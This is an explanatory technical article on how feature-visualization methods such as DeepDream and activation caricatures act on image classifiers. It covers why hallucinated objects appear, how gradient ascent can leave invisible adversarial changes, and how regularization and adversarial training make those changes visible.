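Some neurons in real networks compete in this way. *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models* (Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) studied pairs of neurons in InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet. For each pair, the researchers chose 60 combinations of high, low and negative activations and tried to synthesize an image for each combination five times, starting from different noise each time. In one early layer, the pair whose activations were most strongly opposed on photographs responded to stripes in opposite orientations. It was very difficult to synthesize an image that activated both neurons together.

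The neurons' responses to photographs did not reliably show which ones could be active together. Hamblin and colleagues found another strongly opposed pair without the same barrier. They also tested two pairs whose activations were uncorrelated on photographs. In one, raising one neuron's activation required lowering the other's proportionally, while the neurons in the second pair could both reach high activations with little loss. These are a few selected pairs, so the results do not show how common competition is. But for a pair like the striped one, no choice of weights is likely to strengthen both neurons much.

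### Direction and strength

A weakness of the dot product is that a program can score well by amplifying only the strongest part of the pattern. In the example, where Φ₀ = (2, 1), the activations (8, 1) score 17, and (8.35, 0) score almost as high, at 16.7, even though the second picture no longer activates neuron 2.

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of activations have the same proportions, regardless of their magnitudes. It is the dot product divided by both magnitudes, and it equals 1 when the proportions match. It cannot produce a caricature by itself, because (0.2, 0.1) and (20, 10) both have a cosine of 1 with (2, 1). If the program starts from the photograph and reads the layer after ReLU, the cosine is already 1, so its gradient is zero and the image doesn't change.

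Hamblin and colleagues combine the two measures in an objective that they credit to earlier articles on feature visualization. For activations y and a target h, it is

(y · h)^(p+1) / (‖y‖ ‖h‖)^p

or the dot product times the cosine raised to the power p. They use p = 4. With that setting, (8, 1) scores about 13.4 in the example above and (8.35, 0) about 10.7, so losing neuron 2 now has a clear cost. With p = 0, the cosine drops out and the plain dot product remains.

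Lucid, a library for visualizing neural networks, includes a caricature function, `feature_inversion`, with a similar setting. Its notebook applies the function to a photograph of a dog and a cat, using a layer of InceptionV4, a later classifier in GoogLeNet's family. The example runs for 512 steps and sets the option `cossim_pow` to 0.0.

Judging by its name, the option appears to set the power to which the cosine is raised. If so, a value of 0.0 would make the objective the plain dot product, which matches Mahendran and Vedaldi's first term except for the constant divisor. A user who wants to preserve the proportions of the photograph's activations would choose a higher value.

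mayukhdeb, a blogger who wrote a caricature program for the PyTorch library, raises the dot product to a power instead of the cosine. Setting that power to zero leaves only the cosine, which does not exaggerate anything. The same number can therefore have the opposite effect in two programs that both claim to make caricatures.

The function name in Lucid recalls a related technique, inversion, which tries to reconstruct a photograph from its activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi do this by starting from noise and minimizing ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖², where Φ₀ is now the full set of activations. Multiplying out the square gives

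‖Φ(x)‖² − 2⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩ + ‖Φ₀‖²

before the division. Inversion therefore also rewards a large dot product, but ‖Φ(x)‖² penalizes activations that grow too large. The error reaches zero once the activations match those of the photograph. A caricature has no such target, so the activations can keep growing until the regularizers or the limits on the pixels stop them.

### What changes with the layer

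Mahendran and Vedaldi made caricatures of a photograph of a red fox using every stage of VGG-M, a classifier similar in structure to AlexNet. The areas in the table come from their measurements of the network.

| Layer of VGG-M | Width of the area one neuron covers | What the caricature exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| First block of layers | 7 to 11 pixels | Color, which becomes saturated |
| Second convolutional layer | 27 pixels | Long, linear structures |
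| Fourth convolutional layer | 107 pixels | Round structures |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 139 pixels | The fox's head |
| Fully connected layers | The whole picture | Mixtures of fox heads, several of them new ones in the background |

The area a neuron covers limits what it can detect. A neuron that receives a patch 7 pixels wide cannot distinguish a fox's head from orange fur. Area alone does not explain the whole sequence, because neurons in the fifth convolutional layer cover only about 30 percent more width than those in the fourth, yet the caricature changes from round shapes to a head. The fifth layer also combines the outputs of the fourth, so it can respond to eyes, ears and a muzzle in a particular arrangement.

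Google's experiments showed a similar progression from simple to complex features, with a different network and the layer-wide objective. Mordvintsev and colleagues got strokes and simple ornament-like patterns from lower layers, which respond to edges and their orientations. Higher layers produced complex features or even whole objects. In *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, changing the target from inception_4c/output to the earlier inception_3b/5x5_reduce makes the cloud photograph look more like an impressionist painting, with stronger edges and textures.

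The two sets of results differ mainly at the bottom of VGG-M, where the caricature changed the color and drew no strokes. Otherwise they agree, which suggests that the depth of the layer strongly affects the kind of pattern whichever of these objectives the program uses. Mahendran and Vedaldi report similar caricatures for other photographs and for VGG-VD-16, a deeper classifier. However, both groups described the patterns by looking at the pictures and did not measure them. Mahendran and Vedaldi asked 13 people which images were easier to interpret, but only for inversions.

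Layers with the same number can produce patterns of different complexity in different networks. When Mahendran and Vedaldi visualized single neurons starting from noise, patterns from the fifth convolutional layer of VGG-M seemed about as complex as those from the end of the fourth block and the start of the fifth in VGG-VD-16, a deeper network. The last two layers of VGG-VD-16 gave considerably more complex patterns. A user who changes networks therefore has to test several layers again to find one that draws, say, eyes instead of whole animals.

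### What a caricature adds to an image of one neuron

Mahendran and Vedaldi found most single-neuron patterns from the deeper layers hard to name. One reason they give is that a network may represent something by a combination of activations, none of which means much alone. A caricature amplifies the combination, so the head in the fox's fifth-layer caricature came from all the neurons active in that layer, weighted by how strongly they responded to this photograph.

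A single neuron accounts for only part of what a network detects in a photograph, even when it is easy to say what that neuron responds to. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, GoogLeNet has several detectors for floppy ears, which seem to differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears they respond to. An image synthesized for one detector shows the kind of ear that activates it strongly, but not whether a photograph of a Labrador activated it or which other detectors were active at the same place. A caricature of the Labrador would reflect all the active detectors in proportion to their responses.

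*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also visualizes combinations of neurons by making a separate image for the activation vector at each position and arranging the images in a grid. Larger images mark positions with stronger activations. The grid shows more clearly what the network detected at each position than a caricature does, because overlapping patterns in a caricature can alter one another. Neither picture separates the contributions of the individual neurons in a combination.

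The weights in a caricature measure what the layer detected, which may differ from what affected the label. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates a neuron's effect on a class score by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the score changes with that activation. A neuron with an activation of 5 has an estimated effect of zero if changing the activation does not affect the score, but a caricature still gives it a weight of 5. A large, vivid pattern may come from neurons that had no influence on the label.

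This matters when people use caricatures to investigate mistakes. In one example, mayukhdeb made caricatures of an elephant photograph that someone had altered to make a network classify it as a potted plant. Leaves appeared more strongly in the caricatures from some layers than from others, and mayukhdeb suggests looking for "culprit layers" in this way. The example is a single case without measurements, and the method cannot identify a culprit by itself. A layer with many leaves in its caricature may only be passing on an error from an earlier layer, and its leaf detectors may have had little effect on the final label.

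## Why do animals and buildings appear that were not in the photograph?

When the dreaming program draws birds in a photograph of clouds, the only information it has about birds is in the network's weights. Such a bird is a hallucinated feature, meaning a recognizable pattern that a person would not find in the original photograph. The pattern and its location depend on feedback from one step to the next, the objective, the repetition of filters across the image, the training photographs and the original photograph. The evidence is better for some of these causes than for others.

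### How a slight resemblance grows

Mordvintsev and colleagues attribute the birds in their cloud picture to a feedback loop, in which each step strengthens a slight resemblance to a bird and the next step builds on it. Part of this feedback comes from the growing weights of the layer-wide objective. With any objective, the gradient also changes as the picture changes, and this can add details that nothing in the photograph resembled.

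In an invented example, a bird neuron adds the outputs of a beak detector and an eye detector. In the cloud, the beak detector's weighted sum is 0.3 and the eye detector's is −0.15, which ReLU turns into zero. The gradient passes only through the beak detector, so the first step is computed only to raise the beak sum. But the two detectors share some pixels, and a change that raises the beak sum by 0.2 also raises the eye sum by 0.1.

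| After step | Beak sum | Eye sum | Bird neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.15 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 1.95 |

After two steps the eye detector is active, so the gradient passes through it as well. Each sum now rises by 0.3 per step, 0.2 from its own pixels and 0.1 from the other detector's. The bird neuron gained 0.2 in the first step and gains 0.6 in the third. This example leaves out the program's normalization. Because the network detected a faint beak, the program has added an eye that was not in the cloud.

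The code recomputes the gradient after every step, so the loop certainly exists, but how much it contributes is less clear. Mordvintsev and colleagues illustrate it with pictures of a sky before and after dreaming, not with a controlled comparison. A direct test would compute the gradient once from the original photograph, use it for all 40 steps, and check whether birds still appear.

Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the weights fixed when making their caricatures, yet new fox heads appeared in the background of the fox photograph. This is indirect evidence that a network can hallucinate features without weights that grow, although such weights may make a feature appear sooner or stand out more.

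### No test for whether the feature is there

The objective increases with activation and contains no term for whether the feature is present in the scene. It also sets no level at which the activation is high enough. If a bird neuron responds weakly to a cloud, the optimization can raise its activation by drawing a bird.

In *Modelling phenomenological differences in aetiologically distinct visual hallucinations using deep neural networks*, Suzuki, Seth and Schwartzman (2024) altered photographs to imitate different kinds of human hallucination and generated pictures after 10, 50, 100 and 1,000 steps. When the program changed the pixels directly, without such a limit, the pictures never settled and became steadily less realistic. In another version, the program changed the input of a generator, a second network that had learned to produce realistic images, and the loss of realism leveled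 off after about 200 steps.

These results are consistent with an objective that has no upper limit, and they show that restricting the possible images can stop the drift. They do not isolate the effect of the feedback loop, because repeating the same change 1,000 times would also make a photograph less realistic.

The classifier distributes its probabilities over a fixed list of labels, and Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that it has no background class for rejecting a picture that shows none of them. They also describe such networks as essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images used in training. After many steps, a dreamed picture no longer resembles those images, so it may not contain a convincing bird even when the activation for "bird" is very high.

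The target determines what the photograph must contain for a bird to appear. Google's layer-wide objective does not directly strengthen inactive neurons. A hallucinated bird must therefore start from neurons that respond at least weakly, or from inactive ones that become active when the program strengthens others.

When the user chooses a neuron, the program pushes its activation up at full strength whether or not the neuron responds to the photograph, unless reading it after ReLU leaves it without a gradient. A class score does not have this problem, because the program can read it as a plain weighted sum. The program can raise the score for "volcano" in a photograph of a living room, or turn an iguana into a school bus, as in an example from *Feature Accentuation*.

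Suzuki and colleagues used this difference deliberately. Their classifier was CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet with 1,000 labels, and they compared three targets:

- **A fixed neuron.** They picked five label neurons at random, for flower, bird, mushroom, lamp and volcano. The program raised the chosen one regardless of the photograph.
- **The whole layer.** The program raised all the neurons that the photograph activated, in proportion to their activations. The result could contain features of several categories.
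- **The strongest neuron.** The program raised only the neuron that responded most to the photograph.

The researchers used the fixed neuron to imitate hallucinations that appear spontaneously, and the whole layer to imitate those that grow out of something in view. The choice of neuron strongly affected the content when the target was a label. It mattered much less in the fourth convolutional layer, where the researchers say the neurons detect similar simple features.

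A bird in a dream that amplifies a whole layer is therefore weak evidence that something in the photograph activated bird-related neurons. A bird is not evidence of this if the user chose to amplify the bird neuron.

### Copies all over the picture

A bird detector in a convolutional layer is a grid of identical detectors, one for each position. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured a spacing of 16 pixels between neighboring neurons in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. At that spacing, a photograph of 1,024 by 575 pixels gives each channel about 2,300 positions. Amplifying a slight response at any of these positions can produce another bird.

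Nothing in the objective penalizes a second bird once one has appeared, or requires a head to have two eyes or an animal to have one head. An eye detector's activation depends only on its own patch of the image, so an eye on a cat's haunches can count as much as one on its face. This plausibly explains the extra eyes in Mordvintsev's first picture. Miller adds that the method produced large and small cat-like creatures in the same image because Mordvintsev applied it at several scales.

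Detectors for different things also compete for the same pixels, and neighboring patterns can merge. Google's post names four of the resulting hybrids, including the "Pig-Snail" and the "Camel-Bird".

Repeated filters can't explain every copy. Neurons in the fully connected layers draw on the whole picture, yet caricatures from these layers also contained several fox heads. This is probably because a classifier is trained to label what a photograph shows regardless of how many objects there are or how they are arranged, so a photograph of three monkeys gets the same label as a photograph of one.

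Mahendran and Vedaldi found support for this when they reconstructed photographs of a monkey and a spoonbill (a wading bird) from the activations in one of the last layers of VGG-VD-16. The reconstructions contained several copies of the animal or its parts, at different positions and sizes. They still produced activations in that layer very similar to those of the original photographs.

The two researchers also reconstructed 100 photographs from the layers of AlexNet and checked how the network labeled the results. In most cases, with suitable regularization, it gave more than 80 percent of the reconstructions the same label as the original. Even odd-looking pictures from the deepest layers kept their labels. These experiments show that a network can respond to a jumble of parts much as it responds to a coherent scene. They started from noise, so they do not measure how often dreaming produces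 copies.

Suzuki and colleagues used the Inception Score to measure how clearly their pictures showed a single thing. The score is high when a separate classifier assigns each picture clearly to one label. They tested 32 photographs and their altered versions, and the highest possible score was 32.

| Target | Generator used? | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original photographs) | No | 28.54 |
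| Label neuron with the strongest response | Yes | 22.59 |
| Label neuron chosen in advance | Yes | 19.92 |
| Whole label layer | No | 5.52 |
| Whole fourth convolutional layer | No | 3.42 |

The fall from 28.54 to 5.52 fits the idea that layer-wide dreaming mixes fragments of many objects. But the method behind the low-scoring pictures, unlike the others, both targeted a whole layer and did not use the generator, so the scores do not show how much each difference contributed to the fall.

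### Why dogs are so common

Mordvintsev and colleagues say the network that added animals to their image of clouds was trained mostly on images of animals, so it tended to interpret shapes as animals. Miller mentions 118 dog breeds. If each is one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, dogs make up nearly 12 percent of the labels. Miller finds it unsurprising that dog features appeared in the photograph of a cat, since the network was trained on more dogs than cats.

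The number of labels may matter as well as the number of photographs. To tell 118 dog breeds apart, a network has to detect small differences in ears, muzzles and fur. GoogLeNet, for example, has several detectors for floppy ears. The more dog detectors a layer has, the more likely at least one is to respond weakly to a rounded or furry shape. A weak response is enough to start layer-wide dreaming.

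Google's post also shows pictures from a network trained on Places, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collection of images of places. These pictures are filled with buildings and other architecture instead of animals. Judging by its name, Places205-GoogLeNet, the network has the same basic design as the one in Google's notebook, so the different training images are an obvious explanation for the difference.

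However, the comparison is imperfect because the animals appeared in photographs, while the Places pictures started from random noise and went through repeated zooming. A controlled test would run both networks on the same photographs with the same settings, then count the animals and buildings.

The training data almost certainly influences what appears in the dreams. Neither a photograph of clouds nor the program's instructions contain the shape of a dog, so the shape must come from the network's weights, which are set by training. It is less certain that the number of dogs in the dreams depends on the number in the training set. The choice of layer, the photograph and the competition between neurons could all change the proportions.

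A network can also learn to associate one object with another during training. When Mordvintsev and colleagues synthesized images of dumbbells from noise, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They suggest that the training photographs may never have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it. If so, raising the dumbbell score in a photograph of an empty room could also add an arm. The images show that arms raised the score, but confirming the cause would require checking the training photographs or retraining the network with photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor.

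### What the original photograph contributes

The same post describes how the results vary with the photograph. Horizons tend to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turn into buildings, and birds and insects appear among leaves. The researchers attribute this to features already in the photograph, which bias the network toward certain interpretations.

Buildings may appear along a horizon because it has a long edge with sky above it, as a skyline does. Birds and insects often sit among leaves in photographs, so their detectors may respond slightly to the leaves, much as the dumbbell neuron responded to arms. Both explanations are guesses that the post does not test.

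The layer-wide objective implies that the photograph has some influence on the result, so no experiment is needed to show this. The claim that horizons in particular become towers comes from selected examples, without counts of how often it happened or how often other things appeared.

The post also does not specify which network produced each of these examples. If the towers came from the network trained on places, its training images could explain them as well as the horizon does. An ImageNet network could also have produced them, since layer 4c of GoogLeNet has a channel that responds to houses. A researcher could measure the photograph's influence by varying the photograph while keeping the network, layer and settings the same.

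A finished dream doesn't reliably show what the network detected at the start. Miller writes that a couple of spiders appeared in the background of the cat picture and that the machine seems to have seen spiders there. The spiders may equally have grown from weak responses to lines and textures, over many steps that changed the background. A better test would be to run the original photograph through the network and read the activations of any spider detectors.

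### Is this how people hallucinate?

Miller compares the pictures to pareidolia, the human tendency to see things that are not there, such as a face on the moon. In both cases, an ambiguous shape is taken for something familiar. But a person who sees a bird in a cloud doesn't change the cloud, and a friend may not see the bird. A dreaming program alters the picture of the cloud until the friend sees the bird too. It does this by back-propagating to the pixels, which a classifier does not do when it labels a photograph.

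Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*, tested the resemblance between DeepDream images and psychedelic hallucinations. They applied DeepDream to every frame of a panoramic video of a university campus and showed the result in a virtual-reality headset, calling the system the "Hallucination Machine". Twelve people watched the altered video and the original, and answered 17 questions about each. After correction for multiple comparisons, seven ratings were significantly higher for the altered video, including those for patterns, strangeness and vividness.

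The researchers compared these ratings with those of 15 people who had taken psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, in an earlier study. They found no significant differences after correction and concluded that the experiences were broadly similar, but this is weak evidence because the groups were so small. A separate Bayesian analysis suggested that the video was less intense than the drug, but it established neither a difference nor a similarity on the other questions.

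In a second experiment, 22 new participants tried to hold down a mouse button for one, two or four seconds while they watched. The dreamed video did not change their timing, although people on psychedelics often report that time feels distorted. Strange images alone may therefore not be enough to distort the sense of time.

Greco, Gallitto and colleagues (2021), in *Increased Entropic Brain Dynamics during DeepDream-Induced Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 20 people as they watched a video clip and its dreamed version. Signals from the front of the head were more irregular during the dreamed clip, and fast brain waves showed more connections between recording sites. Studies of psychedelics have reported similar changes, but this study had no group taking a drug. Another common measure of irregularity showed no significant difference between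 the clips. Everyone saw the original clip first, so the order could have affected the results.

In *Simulated visual hallucinations in virtual reality enhance cognitive flexibility*, Rastelli, Greco and colleagues (2022) varied the order and tested 52 people. Eight ratings of the experience rose after the dreamed videos. Participants then listed unusual uses for everyday objects and did a Stroop task, in which they identified the color of a word while ignoring its meaning. The proportion of unique uses did not differ significantly between the two conditions, nor did speed or accuracy on the Stroop task. The claim of greater flexibility rests on less direct measures, such as a network built from the similarities between people's answers and a mathematical model of their decisions.

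All these participants looked at pictures that a computer had altered, so the experiments can show how people react to dreamed images, but not whether a brain produces its own hallucinations in a similar way. Suzuki and colleagues described the parallel in 2017 as "functional (though not computational)".

The 2024 study has the same limitation. Suzuki and colleagues surveyed 81 people who had recently taken psychedelics and interviewed 22 patients with Parkinson's disease, Lewy body dementia or hallucinations caused by sight loss. They report that each group found the images designed for its type of hallucination representative of what its members had seen. But the researchers had chosen the settings to match known descriptions of these experiences, and they say their method does not correspond directly to the underlying disease processes.

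Suzuki (2026), in *Beyond the reducing valve*, adds that DeepDream-style distortions often fail to capture hallucinations that people cannot tell from reality. He says a comparison between networks and brains can be a structural analogy, a useful metaphor or a testable hypothesis. To test such a hypothesis, he proposes experiments that vary the strength of a network's constraints and measure when people judge an image to be real.

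## Why does the same procedure sometimes leave only changes nobody can see?

A program can follow the gradient from a photograph and greatly increase the chosen activation, yet return a picture that looks the same as the original. A pixel change that is too small for people to notice but greatly alters a network's response is called an adversarial perturbation. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) credit a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues with showing that such changes make networks mislabel images. They add that gradient ascent like that in activation maximization can produce these changes.

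*Feature Accentuation* describes how the same pixel gradient from an ordinary network usually has one of two effects on a photograph. Unnatural hallucinations appear all over the picture unless a constraint keeps it close to the original, in which case it doesn't visibly change.

### How one gray level adds up

When the pixels change only slightly, the change in the activation is approximately

Δa ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ

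Here gᵢ is the gradient for color value i, and δᵢ is how far the program moves that value. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the average size of the gradient, ignoring signs, is 0.001 per gray level. If the program moves every value by one gray level, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative, every term in the sum is positive:

Δa ≈ 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 150

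Nobody would notice a change of one gray level out of 255, but an increase of 150 would be enormous for a neuron whose activation is usually below 10.

The effect depends heavily on the direction of each change. If the program moved every value up or down by one gray level at random, the effects on the activation would mostly cancel. With gradient entries of equal size, the activation would typically change by about 0.001 × √150,528, or 0.4. This is why camera noise rarely changes a classifier's answer, while a perturbation of the same size computed from the gradient can.

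A visible change could produce the same increase. If the program changed only 1 percent of the values, roughly a patch of 22 by 22 pixels, it would have to move each by 100 gray levels to raise the activation by 150. The objective depends only on the activation, so both pictures score the same. But the picture with the visible patch is ten times as far from the photograph in Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. A limit on that distance therefore favors small changes spread over the whole picture.

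The estimate of 150 assumes that the gradient stays the same during the change. In a real network, neurons switch on and off as the pixels change, so the actual gain may differ considerably. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, measured the effect of small changes on ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier. It labeled 76.13 percent of the original ImageNet test photographs correctly, but only 0.13 percent after the photographs were altered by 20 gradient steps against the correct label. The alterations had a Euclidean length of at most 3 on a color scale from 0 to 1. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a length of 3 is about two gray levels per color value if the change is spread evenly.

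Google's dreaming program changes the color values by an average of 1.5 gray levels in its first step. If the program stopped there, most people would probably see no difference. The later steps determine whether the change becomes visible and whether it forms a recognizable shape.

### Limits on distance

More steps allow larger changes, unless the program limits how far each pixel may move. Zhu and Cangelosi used such a limit to make adversarial perturbations from photographs. They maximized

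a(x) − λ TV(x − x₀), subject to |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where a(x) is a class score, x₀ is the photograph, and TV is total variation, a measure of the differences between neighboring pixels. After each step, the program moves any value that has gone too far back to the limit. For ResNet50V2, a later version of ResNet-50, they set ε to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6 gray levels. They took 30 steps, but even 30,000 could not have moved a pixel further. Google's program has no such limit and can move the values by up to about 60 gray levels on average over its 40 steps.

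Another option is to subtract a penalty that grows with the distance from the photograph. *Feature Accentuation* reports that penalizing pixel distance tends to leave faint patterns across the whole picture, especially in the background. This happens because pixel distance ignores how the changes are arranged. For example, suppose one gray image of 100 pixels has the value 100 everywhere, a second has 104 everywhere, and a third has stripes alternating between the two values. The plain images are a Euclidean distance of 40 apart, but the striped one is only about 28 from either. A person would notice the stripes before noticing the difference between the plain grays, and the early layers of a network also respond strongly to them. A program can therefore use faint stripes to change the network's response considerably while adding little pixel distance. *Feature Accentuation* penalizes distance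 inside the network instead.

Removing the limit makes visible changes possible, but they may not look like anything. Engstrom and colleagues maximized single neurons in the last layer before the class scores of a standard ResNet-50, taking 200 steps from photographs and from noise. Their distance limit of 1,000 had no effect, because even an all-black and an all-white picture of 224 by 224 pixels are only 388 apart. The activations rose, but the pictures looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting image. Any visible pattern was abstract and hard to make out.

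*Feature Visualization* reports a similar problem with unregularized optimization. After enough steps, some of what the neuron really detects tends to appear, but fine noise dominates the image. To get birds or fox heads instead, the program has to favor broad patterns over fine ones.

### Favoring broad patterns

Spatial frequency is how often a pattern repeats across a given distance. Stripes one pixel wide have the highest frequency an image can contain, while the outline of a head consists mostly of lower frequencies, with some high ones at its edges. Unregularized gradients tend to add a lot of high-frequency detail. The checkerboard pattern in the gradient seems to be part of the cause, but *Feature Visualization* doesn't fully explain the effect.

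| Method | Operation | Effect on frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | Maximize the average of a(τ(x)) over random shifts, rotations and changes of size τ | Weakens fine patterns tied to the network's grid |
| Total variation penalty | Maximize a(x) − λ Σ \|difference between neighboring pixels\| | Favors low frequencies and smooth areas |
| Blurring | After each step, replace x with K ∗ x, where K averages neighboring pixels | Weakens each frequency more the higher it is |
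| Several image sizes | Take steps on a small picture, then enlarge what they added | Favors low frequencies at the smaller sizes |
| Weighted Fourier components | Write x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z) and take the steps in z | Favors low frequencies if w is larger for them |

Random transformations even out the checkerboard, as jitter does in Google's program. Suppose the size of the gradient alternates between 3 and 1 from one pixel to the next. If the program shifts the picture by one pixel before the next step, the pixels that had a 3 get a 1 and vice versa, so each pixel averages 2 over the two steps. *Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a method that reduces high frequencies.

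Total variation adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. A row with the values 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 4 has a total variation of 28. The same values rearranged as 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 have a total variation of only 4. The penalty is therefore seven times as large for the fine stripes as for the single edge. But the edge is still penalized, and the penalty would be much larger for a high-contrast edge between a dark bird and a bright sky. *Feature Visualization* notes that penalizing high frequencies discourages real edges along with noise.

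Blurring has a similar effect. If the program replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each horizontal neighbor's, a vertical stripe pattern that repeats every p pixels keeps a fraction ½ + ½ cos(2π/p) of its contrast:

| Pattern repeats every | Contrast left after one blur | After ten blurs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0% | 0% |
| 4 pixels | 50% | 0.1% |
| 8 pixels | 85% | 21% |
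| 32 pixels | 99% | 91% |

The program can add the pattern again at every step, so the last column applies only to detail it does not add again. Broad shapes build up from step to step, but the blur removes most fine detail as fast as the gradient adds it. A bilateral filter blurs edges less because it averages mainly pixels with similar colors.

When the starting image is a photograph, repeated blurring also erases the photograph's fine detail. A user can avoid this by blurring the gradient, or only the difference between the picture and the photograph. Zhu and Cangelosi similarly penalize the total variation of only this difference, x − x₀, so edges already in the photograph add nothing to the penalty. Their perturbations were still too faint to see, because a smoothness penalty does not loosen a tight limit on distance from the photograph.

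Google's notebook relies on jitter, several image sizes and the absence of a distance limit, without blurring or a total variation penalty. The finest stripes it can add at the smallest size repeat every two pixels, or about every 5.5 pixels after the three enlargements. The program can still add finer noise at full size, where jitter is the main protection. If a user removed the jitter and the smaller sizes and kept only the first step, the code would produce something very close to an adversarial perturbation.

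### Changing frequencies instead of pixels

A Fourier transform, F, describes an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and its inverse, F⁻¹, turns the waves back into pixels. A program can use this to optimize a list of wave strengths, z, instead of the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each entry of z by its own fixed weight in w. These weights are larger for low frequencies, such as w = 1/f for a wave of frequency f. To start from a photograph, the program sets z so that the formula reproduces the photograph exactly. Unlike blurring, this method leaves the original fine detail in place.

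The weights affect each step twice. By the chain rule, the gradient for a wave in z is w times the corresponding wave in the pixel gradient. When the program changes z, the formula multiplies that change by w again to convert it to pixels. A plain gradient step therefore scales each wave in the pixel gradient by w². With w = 1/f, a pattern that repeats 50 times across the picture grows one hundredth as fast as one that repeats five times, if both have the same strength in the pixel gradient.

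*Feature Visualization* and *Feature Accentuation* both use Adam, an optimizer that divides each entry's step by a running estimate of that entry's gradient size. The division largely cancels one of the two factors of w, so the finer pattern grows at about one tenth of the rate instead of one hundredth.

Fine patterns can still form if the gradient consistently pushes the image toward them. The change of variables alters which direction is steepest, but every image that was a maximum before is still a maximum. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads to different images. The paper's images were made in 2,560 steps, with random transformations and separate weights for colors as well.

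Zhu and Cangelosi's update formula uses a Fourier transform without the weights w. An unweighted transform describes the same pixels in another form, so plain gradient ascent on z moves the picture in the same direction as ascent on the pixels. The formula therefore doesn't support their claim that the frequency form inherently suppresses fine noise. Any suppression would have to come from the random shifts, rotations and changes of size in their procedure, or from weights that the formula leaves out.

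*Feature Accentuation* compared three ways of optimizing photographs, using InceptionV1. Optimizing pixels tended to produce adversarial noise, while optimizing weighted Fourier components produced visible, meaningful changes. MACO (magnitude constrained optimization) keeps the strength of each Fourier component fixed and changes only its phase, meaning where the wave's peaks fall. Its changes were also meaningful, but had slightly more noise and less contrast, perhaps because the constraint is too strict for this use. The comparison relies on visual judgment of examples, and the pictures also depended on random crops and added noise. Still, it gives direct evidence that the form of optimization can determine whether an ordinary network produces a visible change in a photograph.

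### Networks trained to resist small changes

The network itself also affects what the gradient adds. In adversarial training, a program looks for the small change to each training photograph that most increases the network's error, and trains the network to give the right label anyway. In 2019, researchers at MIT found that networks trained this way produce recognizable changes with little or no regularization.

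Ordinary training lowers the average error L on the training photographs. Adversarial training instead uses

θ* = arg min over θ of the average of max L(x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label and δ for the change to the photograph. Engstrom and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ε = 3. For each photograph, the program took seven gradient steps of length 0.5 to increase the error, then adjusted the weights to reduce the error on the altered photograph. They also trained a network on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect.

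To a linear approximation, a change of length ε can alter a score by at most ε times the length of the gradient. Adversarial training penalizes large gradients in directions that change the network's answer. Once small, scattered changes have little effect on the network, the program has to move the pixels much further to raise a score by the same amount. This explains why the changes become larger, but not why they look like stripes or legs. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a network trained to ignore changes that people ignore has to rely on features closer to the ones people use.

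They tested this with pairs of photographs. The program started from one photograph and changed its pixels until the activations in the layer before the class scores matched those for the second. With a standard network, the result could still look almost exactly like the first photograph. With the adversarially trained network, it looked like the second. When the researchers limited the distance from the first photograph, the adversarially trained network's activations did not come close to matching until the limit was far larger than 3.

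They then maximized single neurons in the same layer, using 200 steps and no regularization. In the adversarially trained network, each neuron produced the same recognizable concept from different photographs and from noise. To add a feature such as stripes or red limbs while preserving the rest of the photograph, the program stopped as soon as the chosen activation exceeded all the others in that layer. They also made images from noise with VGG16, a standard classifier, using jitter and random rotations. These looked better than unregularized images from standard networks but were still much harder to recognize than those from the adversarially trained network.

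In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used the same approach to raise class scores. For one set of photographs, they trained a ResNet-50 only to distinguish horses from zebras, with ε = 5. They then added stripes to a photograph of a horse in 80 steps of length 0.5. If each step has exactly that length, the color values change by at most about 26 gray levels on average.

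An adversarially trained network can still rely on a shortcut such as the background, and visible changes can reveal it. The researchers trained another version of the horse and zebra network to resist perturbations with a limit on each pixel instead of on the total Euclidean distance. When they raised its "horse" score in photographs of zebras, the results were not plausible horses, and the network seemed to associate horses with blue sky.

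Santurkar and colleagues also created ImageNet images from blurry random seeds that matched the average colors and layout of a class, taking 60 steps within a distance of 40. These images had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But they did worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. The team attributes the discrepancy to the images being essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, including the one that computes the Inception Score. A picture can look recognizable and still contain changes that mislead a classifier.

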